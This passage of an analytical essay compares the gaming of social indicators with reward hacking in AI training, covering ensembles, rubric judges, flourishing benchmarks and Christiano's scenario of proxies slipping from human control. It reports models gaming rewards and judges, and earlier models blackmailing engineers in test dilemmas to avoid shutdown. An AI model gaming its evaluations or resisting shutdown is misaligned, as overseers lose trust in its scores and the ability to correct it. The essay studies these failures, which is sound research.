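Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to stop the system from changing anything the reward omits, which is hard when the omissions are many and partly unknown. The other is to keep updating the reward so that it covers whatever people care about most at the time. They prove that this works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to these updates. Soviet planners also kept changing their indicators, but took years to do so.

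Adding the wrong kind of attribute can do harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that rewarding a means even slightly, as if it were an end, can lead to severe misalignment. In its example, an agent passes through a useful intermediate state on the way to a valuable goal, and after reaching the goal it must wait a long time before trying again. A small reward for the intermediate state is enough to make staying there forever the best policy. Wellbeing indices include many means, such as school enrolment and bank accounts.

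### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. A bad answer that one model scores too highly may still score poorly on the rest, just as drilling for one of ten reading tests does little to raise scores on the other nine.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested groups of five reward models in a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues. They combined the five scores in three ways: by averaging them, by taking the lowest, and by subtracting a penalty from the average when the models disagreed. They also ran a version in which a quarter of the training labels were wrong, to imitate human disagreement.

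With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles finished about 30% higher on the gold score than single reward models when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Taking the lowest score or penalising disagreement among the models stopped over-optimisation, but averaging did not when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

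Two months later, in *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reported a less encouraging result. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five separately pretrained models (pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a large body of general text). All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary answers, but their scores diverged on the answers that optimisation produced. On two of the tasks, two reward models with different pretraining ranked a different answer best out of 16 more than half the time.

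Ensembles beat single reward models here too, and those whose members were pretrained differently did best. But all the members shared some errors, and the optimised outputs exploited them. Summaries became too short when optimised for factual accuracy and too long when optimised for overall quality, and assistants overused stock formats. Taking the lowest of the members' scores doesn't correct an error that every member makes, and in these experiments it did worse than the other ways of combining scores.

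The two studies' results probably differ because of their labels. Coste and colleagues introduced errors at random, so the wrong labels had no consistent pattern for the reward models to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues mostly used human judgements, and if people tend to prefer longer answers, every reward model trained on their choices will learn to score longer answers higher. Researchers have since reduced the computation that ensembles need and looked for more varied members, according to the review in *UMM-RM* (2025).

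### Rewards made of several parts

The members of an ensemble are all meant to measure the same thing, while a composite reward, like a composite indicator, adds up scores for different things.

Ted Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023 to limit each part of a composite reward. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single reward model and describes how it works. The developer first trains against the reward without limits and checks the results with a more trusted judge to find the point at which a higher reward stops meaning better answers. The developer then trains again, aiming for that point and no higher. Moskovitz and colleagues found that when a reward has several parts, these points depend on how closely the parts are correlated, so a developer can't safely set each limit separately.

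This is like capping indicators such as income in the HDI, but better informed, because evidence determines where each cap goes. It also requires a trusted judge, at least for the first round. Developers can combine rewards in many other ways. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists several, including fixed weights and weights that change during training.

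Fixed weights can fail even when every part of the reward is accurate. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, to solve mathematics problems. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Within five training steps, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 out of 3, while the score for correct answers fell from 0.26 to 0.09. The model was now producing short, neatly formatted wrong answers. Once nearly all its attempts looked like this, training had few correct answers left to reinforce.

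The researchers then tried weights that adapt during training, moving towards whichever part lags behind the others, fluctuates or has stopped improving. These are the average results on three mathematics tests:

| Training | Correct answers | Format | Length | Average of the three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
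| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The model that solves the fewest problems has the best composite score of the three. This outcome was not inevitable, because a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, got more answers right after training with fixed weights than before training, and even more with adaptive weights.

### Scoring answers against a rubric

Rubrics take the composite idea much further. A rubric is a list of written criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, such as "tells the user to seek emergency care". A language model, called the judge, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. Developers use rubrics for subjects like medical advice, where no program can check whether an answer is right.

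Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated failures where the judge misapplies the rubric from failures where the rubric leaves something out. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. A panel of three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers against the same rubrics.

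At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Larger trained models, with up to 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern under the weak judge.

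The false credits were of three kinds, in roughly equal numbers. Some answers met only part of a multi-part criterion. Others implied a point but never stated it. The rest were on the right topic but did not make the specific point. The weak and strong judges made these errors in nearly the same proportions, though the weak judge made about seven times as many.

A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

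This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something, and less than 9% was on criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing the facts that a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead. The researchers present this link as a correlation, and they ran each version of the training only once.

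Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found for reward models. They graded a medical model every 20 steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger one. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 20 points from its peak.

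Not every rubric fails this way. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a system that searches documents and writes an answer, trained partly on a rubric distilled from subject experts. Its gains held up under two judges from different model families that were not given the rubric. This may reflect the reward's other component, which came directly from the search results. Also, one of the judges was Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023 that could easily miss faults the panel in the previous study would catch.

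### A sum of criteria against a single verdict

Even with a fixed list of criteria, how they are combined makes a large difference. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with the standard weighted sum. The model's rubric score on a separate set of medical questions rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on criteria written by physicians and not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Those criteria include whether an answer states clearly that the user needs emergency care.

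The fault is full compensation, which means that a gain on one criterion can completely offset a loss on another. If a rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, an answer that leaves out the one piece of advice that matters loses a thirtieth of the score and can regain it with one easy remark. The researchers confirmed this before training the model by editing its answers. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it.

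They then kept every criterion word for word and changed only the aggregation rule:

| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Rubric score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

A single overall verdict did much better than the sum of separate verdicts on the same criteria. Halving the maximum length of answers left the physicians' score at 27.1, so length was not the cause. The researchers' own method rewrites each group of criteria as one requirement and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels all credit for the group. It scored 36.8, still far below the untrained model. The method still adds up the groups' scores, so padding an answer can still raise the total.

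With a weighted sum, scores on this kind of check fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. Judges that saw no rubric also preferred the trained model's writing, so the improvement there looks real, though the researchers could not explain it. All these judges were language models, and nobody tested the medical answers on patients.

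### Training on cases like the test

Developers can also narrow the gap between score and quality by changing what they train on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Earlier models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Training a model on dilemmas similar to those in the test raised its test score but didn't improve its results in separate audits. Judged by the audits, the higher score was inflated, much like the gains in Texarkana.

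Broader training generalised better. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is unlike the situations in the test. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also helped. None of this training involved a rubric or a composite score, but the results suggest that varied training material can provide some of the benefits people hope to get from varied indicators. They also suggest that a test is more informative when the training material does not resemble it.

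### The four predictions

Theory predicts that adding indicators reduces gaming if all of them are about equally hard to game. The ensembles of Coste and colleagues probably came closest to meeting that condition, and their benefit was large. The prediction remains untested for rubrics because none of these experiments compares short and long rubrics that are otherwise alike.

The evidence more strongly supports the prediction that gaming concentrates on whichever indicator is easiest to raise relative to its weight. Models improved on format and length before correctness, and on mentioning a topic before getting it right. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by deliberately biasing a judge to give a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a rigid format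 or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight training runs, starting between step 68 and step 478.

Exploitation began sooner when the feature favored by the biased judge already tended to appear in good answers, because ordinary training then reinforced both. It spread more slowly when the feature was hard to produce. When asked directly, the model produced the rigid format only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. In the two runs without exploitation, the feature probably appeared too rarely for training to reinforce it in time. On a test of following instructions, training with an unbiased judge raised the model's score from 31.7 to 33.3, while training with a biased one lowered it to between 23.7 and 27.3.

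The loss of conciseness and accuracy fits the third prediction, that whatever the score omits will suffer, and more so as the stakes grow. In training, the closest equivalent to stakes is how hard the model is pushed away from its original behaviour. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a penalty that limits this, but the penalty restored the physicians' score only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much.

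Finally, indicators that share a weakness cannot be expected to protect each other. Eisenstein and colleagues found this in ensembles, and Yang and colleagues found it in rubrics when they tested a form of random weighting. At each training step they ignored a random half of the criteria, which left the peak score about the same but reduced the decline afterwards. Late in training, the average score from the stronger judge was 57.4% instead of 50.4% in science, and 30.1% instead of 28.2% in medicine. Ignoring 60% of the criteria was slightly worse than ignoring none, perhaps because too little of the rubric was left.

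Many rubrics repeat the same requirement in different words. If three criteria state one requirement and each has an even chance of being dropped separately, all three are dropped together only one time in eight, so a trick that satisfies them still earns some credit the other seven times. Dropping similar criteria as a group removes the requirement half the time, and this worked better than dropping them separately in both subjects and at every model size.

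Yang and colleagues also gave more weight to the criteria on which a model's answers differed most, but this did worse than leaving the weights alone, at 27.0% in medicine. Adaptive weights had worked for Yuan and colleagues, but the neglected component in their case was a correct answer to a mathematics problem, which is hard to fake. In a rubric, the criteria that best separate answers may be the ones that the model has begun to exploit during training.

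## What does the record imply for an evaluator of human flourishing?

Researchers have begun to evaluate AI models with composite wellbeing scores. Little depends on these scores yet, but some of their designers want developers to use them as targets. A few components already determine much of the result, and closely related models score every dimension. Both are among the conditions that made other indicators easy to game.

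### Scoring answers for flourishing

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark. Its 1,229 questions cover seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. The first six come from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. The project added faith, although VanderWeele had treated religious community as a route to flourishing rather than a component of it.

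Each dimension has three component scores. The first is the share of multiple-choice questions a model gets right. The second is for written answers to questions such as "How can I tell if I am isolating myself too much?" A language model playing an expert marks these answers using 25 yes-or-no questions. The third is for answers to other dimensions' questions that the judge finds relevant. For example, the relationships judge also marks a model's advice on retirement savings if it mentions talking to family. The benchmark takes the geometric mean of the three components, then of the seven dimensions. A harmful answer scores zero whatever else it contains, which sensibly limits how far its strengths can offset the harm.

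The best of 28 models in 2025, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 out of 100. The average was 60.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) is much larger. It turns 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks, including the flourishing one, into 809 measures of behaviour. A language model plays a teenage or adult user for up to six turns and tries to make the tested model fail, and another model judges the conversation. The later turns can reveal failures that a test of single answers would miss. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, at first told a user that it could not understand her as a person would. When she pressed the comparison with her sister, it called itself a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

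Together, ten models showed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it and avoided harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the rest. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviour, such as writing a student's essay, 16.3% of the time.

Both benchmarks score only the answers models give. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that finding out whether people flourish after taking a model's advice would require following them over time. They also had no comparison with human judges. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues made that comparison, and the majority of experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. But on four measures where several experts rated the same conversations, pairs of experts agreed only 44 to 73% of the time, so for some of these behaviours there may be no settled human verdict for a judge to match.

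The judges and the top-scoring models in both benchmarks come from OpenAI. OpenAI's models may simply be better, and Hilliard and colleagues describe the research as mixed on whether judges favour models from their own family. Repeating the scoring with another company's judge would help to show whether favouritism affected the results.

Gloo, the company behind the flourishing benchmark, also has a commercial interest. It supplies "values-based AI" to churches and other faith groups, according to its press release *New Flourishing AI Benchmark Measures Performance of Top LLMs*. It also runs a version of the benchmark that scores answers by Christian standards. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative Insights Report* (2026) states that in December 2025 only one model scored higher on that version than on the general one, and that model was fitted with Gloo's own guardrails. Gloo left its guardrails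 out of the June 2026 tests, which removed the most obvious conflict of interest. Arizona State University's *Future-Proofing Human Flourishing* (2026) proposes a non-commercial alternative focused on learning.

No developer appears to have announced that it trains against either benchmark. Developers of the most advanced models rarely even report results on tests of responsible AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). So nobody can yet show score inflation on a flourishing benchmark, and the case for expecting it rests on how these scores work and on what happened elsewhere.

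### What carries over from schools and hospitals

Official weights already differ from effective ones. The flourishing benchmark gives all 21 components equal weight, but some hardly vary between models. These are scores from 2025:

| Model and dimension | Multiple choice | Written answers | Answers to other dimensions' questions | Dimension score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, character | 80 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
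| GPT-4o mini, character | 6 | 85 | 82 | 34 |
| o3, health | 78 | 92 | 80 | 83 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, health | 23 | 88 | 76 | 54 |

The multiple-choice questions on character ask which of two short stories describes something clearly wrong by ordinary American standards. If GPT-4o mini had answered these as well as o3 did, with no other change, its overall score would have risen from 53 to about 60. Going from the lowest to the highest mark for written answers on character would have added less than half a point to the score.

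The health scores are more worrying. Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, did no better than guessing on four-option questions about medicine, anatomy and nutrition, yet its written health advice scored 88, against 92 for o3. The more likely explanation seems to be that the judge rewards advice that sounds caring and practical and can't distinguish correct advice from incorrect, although everyday health questions may be easy enough for both models.

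Indicators that are easy to improve should therefore attract effort here, as they did in nursing homes. The character questions come from a public test, so a developer could train a model on their format in an afternoon without making it any more ethical. Hilliard and colleagues explain that their mix of questions mainly reflects what was "readily available", which is also how many national indices got their indicators.

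Models can also affect which answers count towards a dimension's score, because the judge decides from the answer alone whether the dimension is relevant. If someone asks about taking a job abroad and the model discusses only the salary, the relationships judge may find nothing to mark, so the model loses no points for ignoring the family the user would leave behind. Hilliard and colleagues recognise this flaw. It resembles a school exempting weak pupils from a test, except that here an answer is exempted because of what it omits.

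Goods that the score leaves out are likely to suffer too. The poor results on learning may be an example. A student who wants an essay by midnight will probably prefer an answer that supplies one, and developers train models partly on such preferences. Adding learning to the score would help with that omission. But Stanford HAI cites research in which improving one aspect of responsible AI made another worse, such as safety gains that reduced accuracy.

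### Ten scores from one judge

Errors on different dimensions will cancel out if they are unrelated, but scores from a single model all depend on the same training data and learned preferences, so their errors may be related.

Suppose one model scores an answer on ten dimensions, and each score has a typical error (standard deviation) of 5 points. Part of the error, typically 4 points, is specific to the dimension. The rest, typically 3 points, is the same on all ten, perhaps because the judge likes a warm and confident tone whatever the subject. The squares add up: 4² + 3² = 5². Averaging ten scores shrinks the specific part and leaves the common part untouched, so the typical error of the average is

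√(3² + 4²/10) ≈ 3.3.

With unrelated errors it would be √(5²/10), or 1.6.

Suppose a developer generates 1,000 answers of equal quality and keeps the one with the highest average score. If the errors follow a bell curve, that score will be too high by about 3.24 times the typical error.

| Dimensions averaged | Inflation, unrelated errors | Inflation, partly shared errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
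| 10 | 5.1 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 9.8 |

Going from ten dimensions to a hundred reduces inflation by less than a point when the errors are partly shared. Adding a second judge whose errors are unrelated to the first's would cut inflation on ten dimensions from 10.6 to about 7.5. Changing the formula does little to counter a tone that raises every score at once. The higher scores would also look like an improvement in every part of life, which is more persuasive than a jump in one.

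In practice, a second judge may share many of the first one's errors, as the members of reward-model ensembles did. Shared errors are also hard to detect from inside a benchmark. In ImpactBench, models rank almost the same by desirable behaviour as by harm avoided, with a correlation of 0.94. Some models may actually be better than others at nearly everything, or the judge's biases may affect both rankings.

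The flourishing benchmark's history is a better hint that something other than quality can move many scores together. GPT-4o mini scored 53 in the original 2025 results and 65 in the December 2025 *Flourishing AI Insights Report*. The average faith score rose from 35 to 79. The two sets of results covered different groups of models, but GPT-4o mini was in both, and its 12-point gain suggests that the scale changed.

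Gloo used the same judges and set-up in December and June, but the scores of two open models changed. GPT OSS 120B improved, with some faith questions going from zero to the 70s and 80s, while Qwen3 235B scored lower on written answers in all seven dimensions. The published weights of an open model don't change, so if Gloo tested the same releases both times, the differences must have come from the judges, the way the models were run, or chance. The judges also found far more of GPT OSS 120B's answers relevant to faith and meaning in June than in December, and Gloo could not explain why.

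### How an AI optimiser differs from an institution

Training searches more widely than any institution can. A school tries a few tactics a year and copies some from its neighbours, while a training run can score millions of answers, including some no human would have thought to try. In the example above, widening the search from ten answers to 1,000 roughly doubles the inflation.

An AI model can also game every dimension at once. A head teacher who drills pupils for the reading test has fewer hours left to drill them for mathematics. But one training run can teach a model dozens of tricks, such as adding a kind word about family or a line about finding purpose, and each takes almost no effort to repeat once learned. Spreading the score across many indicators should therefore protect less against gaming by a model than against gaming by people.

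Other differences make AI easier to control. Researchers can train copies of one model against different scores, ask a copy the same question a thousand times, or rerun old tests after every update. Much of the uncertainty about England's ambulance targets came from having only England and Wales to compare. An AI developer could find out in advance whether a new dimension improves answers or just teaches models to mention it.

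A model has no career, bonus or reputation to protect, so it might describe its own shortcuts if asked, whereas a manager under pressure has reasons to hide them. Training still pushes the model towards high scores, so the lack of a personal motive does more to prevent concealment than to prevent gaming. The developer's staff do have careers, and they may be tempted to choose a judge that scores the model generously, much as World Bank managers looked for convenient data points.

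Measurement also takes less effort. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues scored 48,540 conversations, while England's regulators could only spot-check hospital waiting lists. This makes it easier to run many independent checks, but also to produce hundreds of scores from one judge, which the example shows give almost no protection against gaming.

A model would probably learn to game a flourishing score faster than the record suggests, and the gaming would probably be easier to catch. Catching it would depend on keeping a check that is not used in training.

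### Christiano's society of proxies

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano imagines what might happen if such checks failed across a whole society. He contrasts easily measured goals, such as reducing reported crime or raising someone's reported life satisfaction, with the goals people care about, such as preventing crime or helping someone live a good life. Trial and error works for easily measured goals because feedback comes quickly, while the others require understanding why an action will turn out well. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goals.

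The first half of his scenario then goes in stages. Companies, police forces and legislatures use AI to pursue profit, low complaint figures and the appearance of solving problems. These proxies work for a while, and people really do get richer. When a proxy fails, people notice and improve it or restrict what the systems may do. As the economy grows too complicated for humans to follow, they hand the repairs to AI systems that also pursue something measurable. Eventually human intentions have little influence on where society is going, and there may never be a moment when everybody agrees that things have gone wrong. (The second half concerns AI systems that seek influence for themselves, a separate problem.)

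Soviet planners replaced one faulty indicator after another, as in the middle of Christiano's story. But Soviet citizens always knew that the shops were empty. In Christiano's story, the evidence of failure also becomes harder to see, and nothing in the history of social indicators went that far.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that economists have studied unreliable agents for decades without finding that smarter ones do more harm. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in them are still modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who must hire ministers to run the kingdom, where it is far from obvious that the child would be better off with stupider ones.

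Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* that these models rarely cover this case. Most assume that the employer knows every action the agent could take, and a long search found only two papers in which the employer reasons less well than the agent. Christiano also told them that he doesn't expect unusually large losses on each task. In his scenario, AI systems gain an ordinary amount from each task, and these gains add up to more influence over the future than humans have. The reply answers Hanson's claim that the literature counts against this scenario, but, as Carlier and Davidson more or less concede, it gives no positive reason to believe the scenario.

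A harder objection is that people could stop rewarding a bad measure, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory recommends. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano answered that by then most of those acting in the world, including AI systems, would not want the changes reversed. He also argued, in a discussion of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non-agentic AI*, that organisations with easily measured goals tend to outcompete the rest, so this outcome can happen without anyone choosing it. That is plausible for companies seeking profit but less convincing for governments, many of which have ignored their own wellbeing figures for years without being replaced by rivals that take them seriously.

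Carl Shulman, commenting on the original post, doubted that the halfway stage would last. He argued that people with fairly well aligned AI systems would use them to build better ones and to undo harms such as manipulative news feeds, while people who had already lost the power to do that would soon lose everything else. Christiano agreed that the stage might be short, and said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

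The record supports the early part of his argument, that proxies diverge from goals under pressure and that repairs often fail, but not the idea that every check fails together. Satellites exposed tampering with Chinese air monitors, and insurance claims exposed falls that American nursing homes had not reported, because the people being judged controlled neither source. The scenario depends on whether such checks still work when AI systems run them too, and nobody has evidence on that yet.

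### Monitoring without optimising

The cautious conclusion is to use flourishing evaluators to monitor models, not to train them. An evaluator that overrates warm prose does limited harm if no one selects answers to raise its scores. Its average score may be off, but a sudden fall would still be worth investigating. The census in Campbell's Chicago stayed trustworthy because it wasn't used as a target either.

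Monitoring in this sense rules out selecting models by their flourishing score as well as training on it. A developer that makes five versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score is also optimising for the score, though weakly. If the typical error is 3.3 points, as in the example, choosing the highest-scoring of five equally good versions would inflate the score by almost 4 points, compared with 10.6 points for the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers.

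Measures used for monitoring, however, acquire stakes over time, and the people who build these measures are already planning for it. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) suggests asking users how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation, first for evaluation and then, once validated, as a training signal. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) proposes flourishing metrics as success criteria for AI and for whole economic systems. Hilliard and colleagues call their threshold of 90 points a "target" and hope their benchmark will shape training and perhaps regulation. ImpactBench publishes rankings and "nutrition labels" so that the public can compare models. Publication can be enough to change behavior, as it was in Wisconsin, where public reports alone made hospitals work harder.

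A score that never affects anything would also be pointless. If a model scores badly on learning, its developer should respond. But a developer that keeps adjusting the model until the score recovers is using the monitor as a slow training signal.

Gaming would be slower if the developer trained on one evaluator and an outside body kept another, with unpublished questions, a different judge and some human experts. The outside body could report that models had become worse at supporting learning without revealing which conversations showed it. But this would give up some of the openness of ImpactBench, where outsiders can find faults because anyone can read the transcripts.

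Following up real users would be the most valuable check because it gets closest to their lives, but it would still rely on what people report. Officials in Nantong had to reach residents before the surveyor called in order to coach them. A chatbot trained on its users' later answers would already be talking to them every day. It could learn to make people more satisfied or only more inclined to say they are, and the survey results would look the same either way. That is a strong reason to keep at least some follow-up surveys out of training permanently, even after researchers have validated them.

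The stakes attached to an evaluation do not have to grow. NAEP still has no consequences for schools, and a similar evaluation for AI could publish results for the industry as a whole without ranking models. Developers would then have little to gain from gaming it, but the results would not help a parent choose a chatbot for a teenager.
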